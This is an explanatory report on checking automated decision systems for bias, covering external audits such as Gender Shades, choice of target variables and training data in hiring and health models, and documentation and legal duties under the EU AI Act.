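# Auditing algorithms from outside, choosing their training data, and assessing their social impact before deployment

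## What the three checks are and what each can show

Employers, public agencies and hospitals use computer programs to rank or sort job applicants, benefit claimants and patients who might need extra care. These programs can treat groups unequally, by race, sex or disability for instance, even when nobody intended it. Researchers and regulators have proposed three checks. The organisation that builds a program can carefully choose its training data (the past cases from which the program draws its patterns) and record where the data came from. Outsiders can test how the finished program treats different groups. Before deciding whether to use the program, an organisation can study whom it may affect and how. The argument for requiring all three checks is that such a program cannot be deployed ethically without them.

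### How a hiring model comes to treat groups differently

Suppose an employer gets more applications than its recruiters can read and buys a program to screen them. The provider, the company that builds or sells the program, starts with records of past applicants. Each record contains facts from a résumé and an outcome, such as whether a recruiter invited the person to an interview. A training procedure adjusts the numerical weights in a formula until its output matches the recorded outcomes as closely as possible, and the resulting formula is the model. The deployer, here the employer, uses the model to score new résumés and passes applicants who score above a cut-off to a recruiter.

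The target variable is the quantity the model predicts, and the choice of target can build past discrimination into the model. If the target is "a recruiter invited this person" and recruiters ten years ago passed over capable women, the model will reproduce their habit. How long people stayed in the job can also be a biased target, though it looks more neutral, since women may have left early because of how the firm treated them. Deleting the entry for sex does not remove the bias, because other entries can serve as proxies, which are measured quantities that stand in for a missing one. A career break or attendance at a women's college is often a proxy for sex. If the records contain few disabled applicants, the training procedure has little data on them and settles on weights that suit everyone else.

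Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, blames unrepresentative data for screening tools that shut out qualified workers. Burrows, a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law, writes that the legal question about any screening device is "does it actually measure what the job requires?" The question matters because some differences in pass rates between groups reflect the job's requirements. For example, a screen for licensed electricians will pass more men than women wherever more men hold the licence.

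Someone who reads a good record of the training data can spot a doubtful target or a thinly represented group before the provider builds the model. The record does not show how the finished model behaves, so somebody has to test it to find out.

### Audits and auditors

An audit is an independent evaluation of a system against a stated expectation, made so that others can hold someone to account. This definition follows *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024). It excludes much of what people loosely call auditing, such as engineers checking their own model or researchers studying fairness without examining an actual product.

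An audit's verdict can depend on the expectation stated for the system. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) describes the dispute over COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that it wrongly flagged Black defendants as future reoffenders more often than white ones. The developer replied that the scores were calibrated, meaning that Black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at the same rate. Both sides used the same data but disagreed about which expectation the program had to meet.

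A system is auditable when an independent person can evaluate it, and the process that built it, against set standards. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) distinguishes auditability from transparency, which means that information about the system's design, data and use is available, and from explainability, which means that people can understand how the system reaches its decisions. A provider might publish the full formula of the hiring model and give every rejected applicant a reason, but the system would still be hard to audit if the employer kept no log of who applied and who advanced. An opaque model with complete logs may be easier to audit, although Verma and colleagues say that transparency and explainability both help.

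Audits differ in how independent the auditor is. In an internal audit, employees from outside the engineering team examine their own company's system. In a commissioned audit, the company hires an outside firm to do it. In a third-party audit, the auditor neither built nor uses the system and does not answer to the organisation being audited (the auditee). Academics, journalists and regulators are usually third-party auditors. Writers disagree about whether a hired firm is internal or external. Birhane and colleagues count any auditor with a contract with the auditee as internal, including the "independent auditors" of the EU's Digital Services Act. Verma and colleagues list recognised audit firms among the external auditors. Because the same firm doing the same job can be called either, a reader of its report learns more by asking who chose the auditor, who paid, and who could have blocked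 publication than from the label.

Internal auditors usually have more access than outside auditors but less credibility. In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020) argue for internal audits because employees can see training data and intermediate models, while outsiders can often only submit inputs and look at outputs. Employees can also audit a product before launch, when management can still abandon it. But companies rarely publish their internal audit findings, and Verma and colleagues report that outsiders do not regard such audits as credible.

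Timing changes what an auditor can find. Before launch, an auditor can run last year's applications through the hiring model. After launch, the auditor can examine decisions about real applicants, and these may look different. Vadlamani and colleagues list the reasons: the population shifts, people adapt their behaviour to the system, and new uses emerge. For example, applicants learn which phrases score well, or a recruiter who was supposed to read every file starts reading only the top twenty. But by then the system may already have turned away people it should have passed. Raji and colleagues make this complaint about external audits, which tend to come after deployment. Outsiders often have no choice, because they can audit a system before deployment only if its owner invites them or the law requires it (Diakopoulos 2026, *Auditing AI Behavior*).

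### How an impact assessment differs from an audit

An impact assessment is a documented study of whom a planned system may affect and how, made before the decision to deploy it. *Examining the Black Box*, a 2020 guide from the Ada Lovelace Institute (a British research institute) and the charity DataKind UK, calls this kind of study an "algorithmic risk assessment" and reserves "algorithmic impact evaluation" for research into a system's effects once people are using it.

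Audits of algorithms for bias developed from social science experiments, while impact assessments developed from the studies that environmental law requires before construction and from similar exercises in data protection. Different people also carry them out. The organisation that builds or commissions a system normally writes the impact assessment itself, with inside knowledge and a stake in the result.

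Auditors and assessors also ask different questions. An auditor of the hiring model measures whether it advances women at a lower rate than men. An assessor asks whether the employer should automate this step at all, and what will happen if it does, such as whether a timed online test will exclude applicants who use a screen reader and whether a rejected person can reach a human being. Much of this is forecasting, which can be wrong in ways that a count of decisions cannot, but a count will miss some of what the assessor considers. Raji and colleagues borrow a comparison from environmental studies, in which a power plant can produce electricity without interruption while polluting its surroundings.

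### Counting the difference

Say that 100 men and 100 women apply, and that the hiring model advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. A group's selection rate is the share of it that receives the favourable outcome, so the rates are 0.50 and 0.40. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group:

0.40 ÷ 0.50 = 0.80

The demographic parity gap is the difference between the two rates, 0.50 − 0.40 = 0.10, or ten percentage points. If the model gives scores instead of a yes or no, the gap is the difference between the two groups' average scores. It is useful to report both the ratio and the gap. If the model had advanced only 5 men and 4 women out of the same 200 people, the ratio would still be 0.80, but the gap would be only one percentage point.

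The best-known threshold for the impact ratio is the four-fifths rule, from US guidelines on employee selection (EEOC, 1978). Federal agencies generally regard a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact, but not a ratio above it. The ratio in the example is exactly four-fifths, which the rule doesn't cover. With 39 women instead of 40, the ratio would be 0.78, which agencies would generally regard as evidence of adverse impact.

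It is a rule of thumb, and the EEOC allowed for exceptions both above and below the threshold. A smaller difference can still amount to adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, or if the employer discouraged some groups from applying. A larger difference may not amount to adverse impact if it is based on small numbers. For example, if 5 of 10 men and 4 of 10 women advance, the ratio is again 0.80, but one more woman advancing would raise it to 1.0 and one fewer would lower it to 0.6.

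An employer whose screen has an adverse impact can defend it with evidence from a validation study that it predicts or reflects performance in the job, but should also look for an equally valid method with less impact. The agencies look first at the hiring process as a whole, and if the final selection shows no adverse impact, they usually leave the separate stages alone. An auditor who applies the four-fifths rule to the screening program by itself is therefore using a stricter test than the agencies ordinarily would.

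The EEOC may rescind the interpretive portions of the guidelines. In July 2026 the National Law Review reported that the agency's agenda projected a final rescission in November, effective January 2027, and that other agencies' use of the guidelines would not change. By October the EEOC had sent the proposal to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Auditors could still compute the ratio after a rescission, but they would no longer have the EEOC's own account of when a low ratio counts against an employer.

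### Where algorithm auditing came from

The method began as a field experiment in the 1970s, when economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed audit studies to detect racial discrimination in housing. Researchers later sent employers matched résumés that differed only in the name, "Emily" on some and "Lakisha" on others, and compared the replies. Because the researchers assigned the names at random, a consistent difference in replies points to the name as the cause.

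Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014), in *Auditing Algorithms*, proposed applying this method to internet platforms. Their opening case was SABRE, American Airlines' flight reservation system, which often listed American's flights ahead of shorter and cheaper ones. The airline's president told Congress that it had built the system to gain this advantage. In 1984 a US regulator responded by requiring disclosure of the ranking criteria. Sandvig and colleagues doubted that disclosure would be enough for modern software. They argued that nobody was going to find a line of code telling the computer to discriminate, and that harmful behaviour might appear only when the code ran on particular data. They pointed to the discussion site Reddit, where part of the ranking code was public and expert programmers still disagreed about what it did.

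They set out five ways to audit a platform. A researcher could read the code, survey the platform's users, send it automated queries, create fake user accounts, or recruit real people as testers. They thought recruiting testers was the most promising, partly because US anti-hacking law made the automated methods legally risky. They also noted that older housing studies estimated discrimination across many landlords without drawing conclusions about any one of them, whereas researchers who audit a search engine are accusing a particular company, which can be expected to fight back. They called for "regulation toward auditability", including legal exceptions for audits in the public interest.

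*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), the study that made algorithm audits widely known, tested face classifiers, which guess from a photograph whether a person is a man or a woman. Buolamwini and Gebru suspected that existing test sets hid errors because they contained so few darker-skinned women. They assembled photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, countries they chose for having many women in parliament and a wide range of skin types. A dermatologist assigned the final skin type labels on a standard six-point scale, which the researchers then split into lighter and darker halves. In April and May 2017 they ran the photographs through products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++.

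| Error rate (%) | All | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 10.0 | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 12.1 | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

Darker-skinned women made up about a fifth of the photographs but more than 60% of the errors for every product. A buyer who saw only the first column would have thought all three products were good enough to use. To check whether lower-quality photographs from the African parliaments explained the disparity, Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at South Africa, whose pictures were consistent in quality and covered the widest range of skin types. The pattern held there, and every error Microsoft's product made on the South African pictures involved a darker-skinned woman.

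One of the two auditors, Gebru, worked at Microsoft Research at the time, and Microsoft was one of the three companies tested, so the audit may not count as "third-party" in the strict sense. The design leaves limited room for favouritism because the auditors tested all three products on the same photographs.

*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018. All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the original audit, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Two companies that the first study had not named did much worse on the same group, with error rates of 31.4% for Amazon and 22.5% for Kairos, a smaller firm. Being named seems to have made the difference, although nobody can say how fast Amazon and Kairos were improving without the publicity, because *Gender Shades*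 had not tested them in 2017.

*Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades*, published by the Algorithmic Justice League, the campaign group Buolamwini founded, reports that IBM has since stopped making facial recognition software and that Microsoft announced it would retire gender classification. The group no longer gives out the photographs, many of which are now covered by EU data protection law. It offers the products' original answers instead. Others can use these to check the arithmetic, but they can't run the same test on a new product without the photographs.

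### Two readings of "precondition"

Calling the three checks preconditions for ethical deployment can mean that they are necessary, so that deploying a screening program without them is unethical. It can also mean that they are sufficient, so that a program that passes all three is fit to deploy. People who call for the checks do not always say which they mean, and evidence for one claim is poor evidence for the other.

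An unchecked program might treat groups equally by luck, so the checks are not strictly necessary for an equal outcome. Without them, though, the deployer has no good reason to believe in that outcome, and a rejected applicant has no way to find out. Verma and colleagues argue something similar when they say that auditability makes outside scrutiny and accountability possible. *Gender Shades* supports part of the case, since it split results by group and found a difference of up to 34 percentage points that a respectable overall accuracy had hidden. An employee of any of the three companies could have done the same with suitable photographs, so the study is stronger evidence for testing by group than for testing by outsiders. A better argument for outside testing is that the companies' documentation gave no results on existing gender classification benchmarks.

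Most third-party audits happen after deployment. To make them a precondition for deployment, a legislature or a buyer would have to give outsiders access to systems that are not yet in use.

The sufficient reading requires much more. A program that advanced applicants by coin toss would have an impact ratio close to 1 in any large pool, but it would not help the employer identify who can do the job. The Ada Lovelace Institute warns that a system that passes an audit for gender bias may still discriminate in other ways. Diakopoulos notes that some effects on society are not suited to auditing. Even a sound audit only produces information that somebody else has to act on, and often nobody does. Birhane and colleagues gathered 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022, along with work by journalists, regulators, law firms and others, and found that only a subset had led to the accountability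 their makers wanted.

Defending the view that the checks are sufficient would require showing that organisations that carry them out act on the results, and that unequal outcomes shrink when they do. Error rates did fall after *Gender Shades*. Microsoft still dropped the feature because it had decided against offering a general-purpose tool that is supposed to infer gender or emotion from a face, a question that lower error rates could not have settled.

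## Choosing the training data

Before a provider trains a hiring or health model, someone has to decide what the model will predict, whose records it will learn from, which facts about each person to keep, and whose judgements to treat as the right answers. For a text model, someone also has to decide which text to discard. A mistake in any of these decisions can produce unequal outcomes even if every later step goes well.

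### The target variable

Hospitals that run extra-care programmes want to find the patients with the greatest medical need. Nobody records need as a single number, but insurers record every payment, so developers often train a model to predict a patient's future cost as a proxy for need.

Suppose a health system spends 1,000 dollars per unit of need on patients in one group and 800 dollars on patients in another, because the second group has more trouble getting appointments. The programme takes anyone with a predicted cost of at least 5,000 dollars. Dividing the cutoff by the spending per unit gives the need at which a patient qualifies:

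First group: 5,000 ÷ 1,000 = 5 units

Second group: 5,000 ÷ 800 = 6.25 units

A patient in the second group with 6 units of need costs 4,800 dollars and misses the cutoff, while a healthier patient in the first group with 5 units qualifies. Even if the model predicts everyone's cost perfectly, members of the second group have to be 25% sicker to qualify. The hospital could lower the second group's cutoff to 4,000 dollars, but it would then be applying different rules to different groups. It would also have to measure need to find the right cutoff, and it could then train the model on need instead of cost.

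Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues described a very similar case in US hospitals in *Science* in 2019. The algorithm was one of a class of commercial tools that, by industry estimates, score roughly 200 million people in the United States each year. At the hospital in the study, patients above the 97th percentile of the risk score automatically became candidates for a care programme, and those above the 55th went to their own doctor for a decision. The researchers compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients with their later medical records. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, 26% more than the White patients' average of 3.8.

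Black patients in the sample cost more on average than White patients, at 8,442 dollars a year compared with 7,540, so total spending would not have raised suspicion. But they also had more active chronic illnesses, with an average of 1.90 compared with 1.20. Dividing cost by illnesses gives about 4,400 dollars per illness for Black patients and 6,300 for White patients. This measure is crude, since some illnesses cost far more to treat than others, but it fits the paper's explanation that unequal access to care reduces spending on Black patients.

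Obermeyer and colleagues estimate that closing the gap in illness between Black and White patients with the same score would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. A better target is the obvious way to close that gap, but a hospital that replaces cost with another imperfect measure of need may close only part of it.

To test a target, the provider takes a second measure that is closer to what the deployer wants and compares groups at the same score. If R is the score and Y the second measure, an unbiased score satisfies

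E[Y | R, White] = E[Y | R, Black]

which means that White and Black patients with the same score have the same average Y. The health algorithm fails this test when Y is the number of chronic conditions. Checking the model against its own target would not have exposed the problem, because, as *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* points out, models of this kind predict costs equally well for both groups. That paper offers a way to compare targets before building the full model. Its researchers took a race-balanced sample of 1,024 patients, 3% of the data, and labelled each one with total costs, avoidable costs and active chronic conditions in turn. They report that samples this small are enough to identify the least biased of the three.

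### The population sampled

A training procedure usually minimises total error, so it gives little weight to a group with few records. Suppose a provider has the files of 900 applicants without a disability and 100 with one, and can train two versions of a model. Version A gets 5% of the first group wrong and 30% of the second, which makes 45 + 30 = 75 errors. Version B gets 8% of each group wrong, which makes 72 + 8 = 80 errors, so the procedure selects A. With 500 files from each group, A would make 175 errors and B would still make 80, so the procedure would select B.

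Records can also be missing for reasons related to the outcome. An employer knows how long people stayed in a job only if it hired them. If its recruiters hold women to a higher standard, the women in its records are few and unusually strong, and the records don't show how the women they rejected would have done. Insurance claims have similar gaps when patients cannot get to a doctor.

A reviewer can begin by comparing the make-up of the sample with that of the people the model will assess. For a warehouse job in Leeds, those people are the applicants, who may differ from the general population. The reviewer then needs error rates for each group, since the overall rate of 7.5% in the example hides a rate of 30% for one group. If the model does badly on one group, the provider can retrain it several times, adding more of that group's records each time. If the group's error rate keeps falling,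 more records should help. If it levels off while still high, the problem is probably in the features or the labels.

### The features kept

Providers often drop race and sex from the data and keep everything else. The remaining data can contain proxies for race and sex, which undo much of the effect of dropping them. Kusner and Loftus point out in *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms* (2020) that in parole decisions, the number of previous offences can reflect racial bias in past policing.

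Keeping everything else can also do harm. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, examine models that predict a proxy, such as arrest, when the deployer cares about something else, such as crime. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed district. It takes fewer offences to build up an arrest record there, so that person has probably offended less often. A model that includes the district will correctly predict that this person is more likely to be arrested again. A judge who reads the prediction as a risk of crime will rank the two people in the wrong order. The argument assumes that the district itself has little effect on how people behave.

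Their general result concerns a model that is linear in a feature Z and also uses other features X. Dropping Z reduces the mean squared error on the true outcome Y whenever, with X held fixed, Z is correlated with the proxy Y′ and is either uncorrelated with Y or correlated with it in the opposite direction. When the proxy differs from the true outcome only by independent noise, extra features generally help, in line with the usual advice.

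They tried this on the public version of the health data, which contains synthetic values that approximate the real ones. Both models predicted future cost. The larger used 150 features, including past costs and demographics, and the smaller used 128 features describing current health. They tested how well each model found patients who had at least three chronic diseases in the following year. At every programme size, the smaller model found more of these patients and enrolled more Black patients.

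This test requires the true outcome, which is in the health data but not in criminal records. For 25,918 felony arrests in a large US county, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues had to simulate who reoffended, and which model performed best depended on the relationship they assumed between neighbourhood and crime. They advise developers who lack the true outcome to collect it for a small subset of people if at all possible, and otherwise to check whether the choice of features stays the same under a range of plausible assumptions.

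*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes a test for proxies that does not need the true outcome. For each decision, the auditor uses Shapley values, a standard method, to calculate how much each feature raised or lowered the score. The auditor then trains a second model to predict each person's group from these contributions alone. If its predictions are better than chance, the first model is treating the groups differently, even if their selection rates are equal. The rates can be equal when one feature raises women's scores, another lowers them, and the two effects cancel out. A legitimate requirement such as the electrician's licence can also produce this result, so the auditor still has to ask whether the job needs it.

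### Who assigns the labels

The label is the value of the target that someone or something assigned to each record. Even when the target is the right one, the labels can be wrong more often for one group than another. For example, a model might be meant to predict speeding from records of speeding tickets. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite a study that used the movement of mobile phones to estimate how much people sped, and found that police issued tickets at different rates in different neighbourhoods even after accounting for actual speeding. They also cite research in Seattle, where police concentrated on certain areas and so were more likely to arrest Black people who delivered drugs than white people who did. Both studies exposed the bias by using a second measurement that did not depend on the police.

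Employers rarely have a second measurement of whether an applicant deserved an interview, but they can test their recruiters with matched résumés like those of "Emily" and "Lakisha". Kusner and Loftus suggest testing doctors the same way, with two patient profiles that differ only in a detail related to ethnicity. They warn that few aspects of a person's background can be varied as easily as a name, so these experiments can underestimate discrimination.

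A common check on labels is to have two people label the same records and see how often they agree. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, had two linguistics students decide whether to remove each of 500 sentences from a training set. The students agreed 85% of the time, which sounds high, but both voted to keep most sentences and would have agreed often by luck. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

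κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The students' kappa was 0.46. Working back from that figure gives an expected chance agreement of about 72%, so their actual agreement was a little under halfway between 72% and 100%. A low kappa suggests that the labels depend on who assigned them, but a high kappa does not rule out bias, because two recruiters with the same prejudice will agree with each other.

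### How pymetrics built its training sets

The vendor pymetrics trained its models on data from employers' current staff rather than on recruiters' labels. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) describes how the pymetrics system worked at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played 12 or 16 online games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed, trust and planning ability. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish players who already worked in the role from random profiles in its database. The employer chose at least 50 of these workers as the positive examples. The model scored each applicant from 0 to 1, and the usual threshold for a recommendation was 0.5.

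This design assumes that an employer should want more people like those it already employs. Everyone in the positive set got through the old hiring process and has not yet left, so any bias in that process carries over into the training data. The employer can limit the set to its best performers, but then the labels are based on its opinion of who is best.

It also assumes that a random profile can represent someone unsuited to the job, although some of the people profiled would have been good at it. And because the negative set may contain no one who did the job badly, the model learns what distinguishes the firm's staff from other players, which may have little to do with what distinguishes good staff from bad. Suppose 40 of the 50 employees are men, but only half of the random profiles are of men. Any game that men and women tend to play differently will then help the model separate the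 two sets, whether or not the skill it tests matters at work.

The other assumption is that how people play these games is related to their job performance. Bommasani and colleagues cite critics who doubt this, but did not test it themselves. A provider could test it by scoring employees who were not in the training data and whose work has been independently assessed. If strong and weak performers get similar scores, the model is measuring resemblance to current staff.

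Pymetrics knew that its models could pick up group differences and tried to remove those differences during training. In a study that the company funded, outside researchers inspected seven of its models and confirmed that each had a constraint against adverse impact. Bommasani and colleagues nevertheless found adverse impact against Black applicants in about one position in ten.

### Filtering text for language models

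A provider may build its screening tool on a language model, which has learned from a very large amount of text, much of it from the web. Developers use automatic filters to remove text that is obscene, abusive, poorly written or in other languages. If a filter discards one group's writing more often than another's, the model has less of that group's writing to learn from.

*The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (2025) explains how this can happen even with a seemingly uncontroversial filter. To build an English data set, a developer uses a program that scores how likely each document is to be in English and drops those below a chosen threshold. The program gives lower scores to non-standard and minority forms of English, so they are removed along with documents in other languages, and the resulting model handles them badly. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*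 (2026) claims more broadly that web scraping and quality filtering tend to over-represent native English speakers from wealthy Western countries. It cites studies in which language models did worse on non-standard dialects at tasks from translation to answering questions.

The direct way to test a filter is to run it on text from writers whose dialect is known. *Data Caricatures* (2025) tests 16 filters this way, and also finds that African American Language is often underrepresented in the training collections behind open models. The filters produce different kinds of output, such as probabilities, ratings and measures of how surprising a text is. To compare how each filter treats African American Language and mainstream white English, the researchers convert the outputs to a common scale by subtracting each filter's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. As early as 2021, researchers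 showed that the list of banned words used for C4, a large public collection of web text, removed a disproportionate amount of African American Language.

Stranisci and colleagues ran four filters over sentences from a large web archive and compared the results by whom the sentences mentioned, rather than by who wrote them. The C4 word list, which consists of sexual vocabulary, flagged 76.8% of the sentences that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned people who are not transgender. These percentages are high partly because the comparison covers only sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged, so they do not measure how much of all writing about transgender people the list would remove. A list of slurs had the opposite effect, flagging 3.5% of the sentences about transgender people and 5.7% of the others, because it contains no slurs aimed at transgender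 people.

The two students in that study would have kept 88.5% of the sentences that a filter had flagged. This suggests that the filters discard a lot of harmless text, but the researchers chose many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed, so a random sample might have given a lower figure. A developer can repeat the check with little effort by reading a few hundred discarded documents before deleting the rest.

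### Reweighting and resampling

If a provider finds an imbalance in its data, it can adjust how much each record counts. Suppose it has 60 past applications from men and 40 from women, and recruiters invited 30 of the men (50%) and 10 of the women (25%) to interview. Recruiters invited 40% of applicants overall, so if sex had made no difference, they would have invited 60 × 0.40 = 24 men and 40 × 0.40 = 16 women. The weight for each kind of record is the expected number divided by the actual number.

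| Records | Actual | Expected | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, invited | 30 | 24 | 0.8 |
| Men, not invited | 30 | 36 | 1.2 |
| Women, invited | 10 | 16 | 1.6 |
| Women, not invited | 30 | 24 | 0.8 |

With these weights, the invited men count as 24 out of 60 and the invited women as 16 out of 40, so both rates are 40%. Resampling reaches the same balance by repeating some records and dropping others. The provider draws 16 records from the 10 invited women, keeps 24 of the 30 invited men, and adjusts the other two rows in the same way.

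Either method can also boost a group that is merely small. In the earlier example of 900 applicants without a disability and 100 with one, a weight of 9 on each disabled applicant makes the groups count equally. Version A of the model then has a weighted error count of 45 + 270 = 315 and version B has 72 + 72 = 144, so the training procedure switches to B. The price is precision. Statisticians estimate the effective size of a weighted sample by squaring the sum of the weights and dividing by the sum of the squared weights:

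(900 × 1 + 100 × 9)² ÷ (900 × 1² + 100 × 9²) = 1,800² ÷ 9,000 = 360

An average over these 1,000 weighted records is about as precise as one over 360 unweighted records. The model still has only 100 disabled applicants to learn from, and if a few of them are unusual, the weights magnify their effect on the model.

Weights cannot correct wrong labels. The women whom recruiters wrongly turned down are still recorded as "not invited". If recruiters invited only women without a career break, the ten invited women all have unbroken careers, and giving them extra weight makes the model favour such women even more. Weights also cannot fix a badly chosen target. The model in the cost example already predicts every patient's cost perfectly, so no weighting can improve its predictions. Nor can weights help a group with no records, because there is nothing to weight.

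The provider also has to know which group each person belongs to. Balancing by sex alone may leave Black women as badly off as before. The calculation above treats the whole difference between men and women as an error, which would be wrong if part of it came from a real requirement such as the electrician's licence. Balanced training data do not guarantee balanced decisions about new people, so a deployer that reweights its data, as Amsterdam did for a model that checked welfare applications, still has to test the resulting model.

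### What Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act turns many of these choices into legal duties for providers of "high-risk" systems, which include tools for recruitment and for deciding on public benefits. The European Commission's online *Article 10* gives the current wording, including the amendments of July 2026. The article applies to the data used for training, validation (tuning the model during development) and final testing.

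| Choice | Duty under Article 10 |
|---|---|
| Target variable | Address the design choices, and set out what the data are supposed to measure and represent |
| Population | Use data that are relevant and "sufficiently representative", with suitable statistical properties for the people the system will be used on, and take account of the place and setting of use |
| Source of the records | Address how the provider collected the data, where they came from and, for personal data, why someone first collected them |
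| Labels and filtering | Manage annotation, labelling, cleaning, updating, enrichment and aggregation |

Providers must also assess whether they have enough suitable data and identify gaps that would prevent compliance. They must look for biases that could harm health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and take appropriate measures against those biases. Recital 67, an explanatory passage reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, clarifies that the quality standards also cover labels. A new Article 4a governs when providers may use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to look for bias.

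Article 10 requires data to be "sufficiently representative" and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors, in view of the system's purpose. This is weaker than the Commission's summary, which describes the required data as "representative, and free of errors". The article sets no minimum number of records per group and no maximum error rate, so a reviewer has to judge the provider's reasoning. The duty to state what the data are supposed to measure may be the most useful part, because a developer who had to write "we assume that cost measures medical need equally well for all patients" might have checked whether it was true.

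These duties are not yet in force. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them, on the grounds that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Parliament had approved the change in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), a press release. The official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, gives these dates:

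- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment and public benefits.
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices.
- 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities that were on the market or in use before the rules began to apply.

Other systems already on the market or in use by the relevant date are exempt from the duties unless their design changes significantly after it. According to the amendment's preamble, a provider that has lawfully sold even one unit before the date may keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design stays the same. A hiring model launched in November 2027 could therefore remain exempt from Article 10 for years. For models that providers retrain every few months, the exemption will depend largely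 on whether regulators regard new training data as a significant change of design.

### Better data or a better objective

Article 10 is based on the idea that good data will keep a system from discriminating, which is true for some failures. When a model does badly on disabled applicants because its training data includes few of them, the natural remedy is to add more of their records. Similarly, Kusner and Loftus think that software that struggles to detect the faces of Black people was probably trained largely on images of white people.

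The health algorithm is the standard counterexample. The problem was that it predicted spending, and a larger sample would have made that prediction more exact. Extra features would not have helped either, given that Zanger-Tishler and colleagues got better results by removing some. A reviewer who asked only whether the data were accurate, complete and representative could have approved them, since the bills were real and the patients were the hospital's own.

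The fix was still a change of data, from bills to diagnoses, but only someone who had already questioned the objective would have known to make it. Need may also be the wrong objective. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that health systems assume the neediest patients will benefit most from extra care. If that assumption is wrong, even a model that ranks need perfectly will send nurses to people they cannot help much. To predict benefit, a hospital would have to estimate how patients fare with and without the programme, which is harder than predicting who will be ill.

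Kusner and Loftus argue that some tasks should not be automated at all. They write that a more accurate model for predicting where crime will occur would not address many of the ethical concerns about policing. They consider it a warning sign when something like ethnic origin influences nearly every piece of information in the data, because then the underlying system needs to change and a better model would only hide the problem.

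The target is therefore the first thing to check, since no later work on the data can make up for a bad one. Checking it is harder in hiring than in medicine. The hospital could compare the cost predictions with diagnoses it had on file, whereas an employer that wants to predict job performance usually has only supervisors' ratings, which may carry the same bias as recruiters' decisions. The employer may need to run work trials, or have several people assess the same work without knowing who did it, before it has a target worth predicting.

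## Keeping records of data so that others can check it

Even if a provider chooses its target and data carefully, outsiders can confirm this only from records the provider kept. Suppose a warehouse company rejects an applicant, who suspects that the screening model marks people down for career breaks. To find out, an investigator has to trace the rejection back to the past cases the model was trained on.

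### From a rejection back to the data

The investigator starts with the employer's log of decisions. A useful entry records the date, the model version, the applicant's details as the model received them, the score, the cut-off that day and what the recruiter did next. The model version is needed because a provider that retrains its model every month may have replaced the version that scored an applicant before anyone complains. The provider therefore needs a register that links each model version to the code, settings and exact version of the training data that produced it.

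For that version of the data, the investigator will want to know:

- where the records came from, and on what terms the provider may use them
- what instructions the recruiters or other labellers followed, and when these changed
- which records the provider excluded, how many, and why
- how the provider altered the remaining records, for instance by filling in blanks

Exclusions are the easiest to lose track of, because a finished file shows no trace of the rows that someone deleted.

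Organizations also have to keep records long enough for others to check them. The EU's AI Act will require providers and deployers of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months, and providers to keep technical documentation for ten years after a system goes on the market. These duties, like those in Article 10, begin in December 2027 for hiring systems. An employer that keeps logs for only the minimum period and has one audit a year will have deleted half the year's logs before each audit. In the United States, federal rules require private employers to keep application records for one year. California has required four years since October 2025, and its rule covers data from automated decision systems.

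### Datasheets and their relatives

In *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), Gebru, one of the two auditors in *Gender Shades*, and colleagues proposed that every dataset should come with a standard document, like the data sheet for an electronic component. The document has more than fifty questions about why the dataset's creators made it, what it contains, how they collected and processed the data, what the dataset is suitable for, and who distributes and maintains it. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) reproduces many of these questions. For data about people, the questions include whether the dataset identifies groups such as genders or races, and whether the information came from the people themselves or from third parties.

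*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that an organisation admit a training dataset to its registry only if it has a datasheet, and that the datasheet explain how the provider dealt with missing values. If a provider fills in missing entries for years of experience with the most common value, later users need to know which entries are real.

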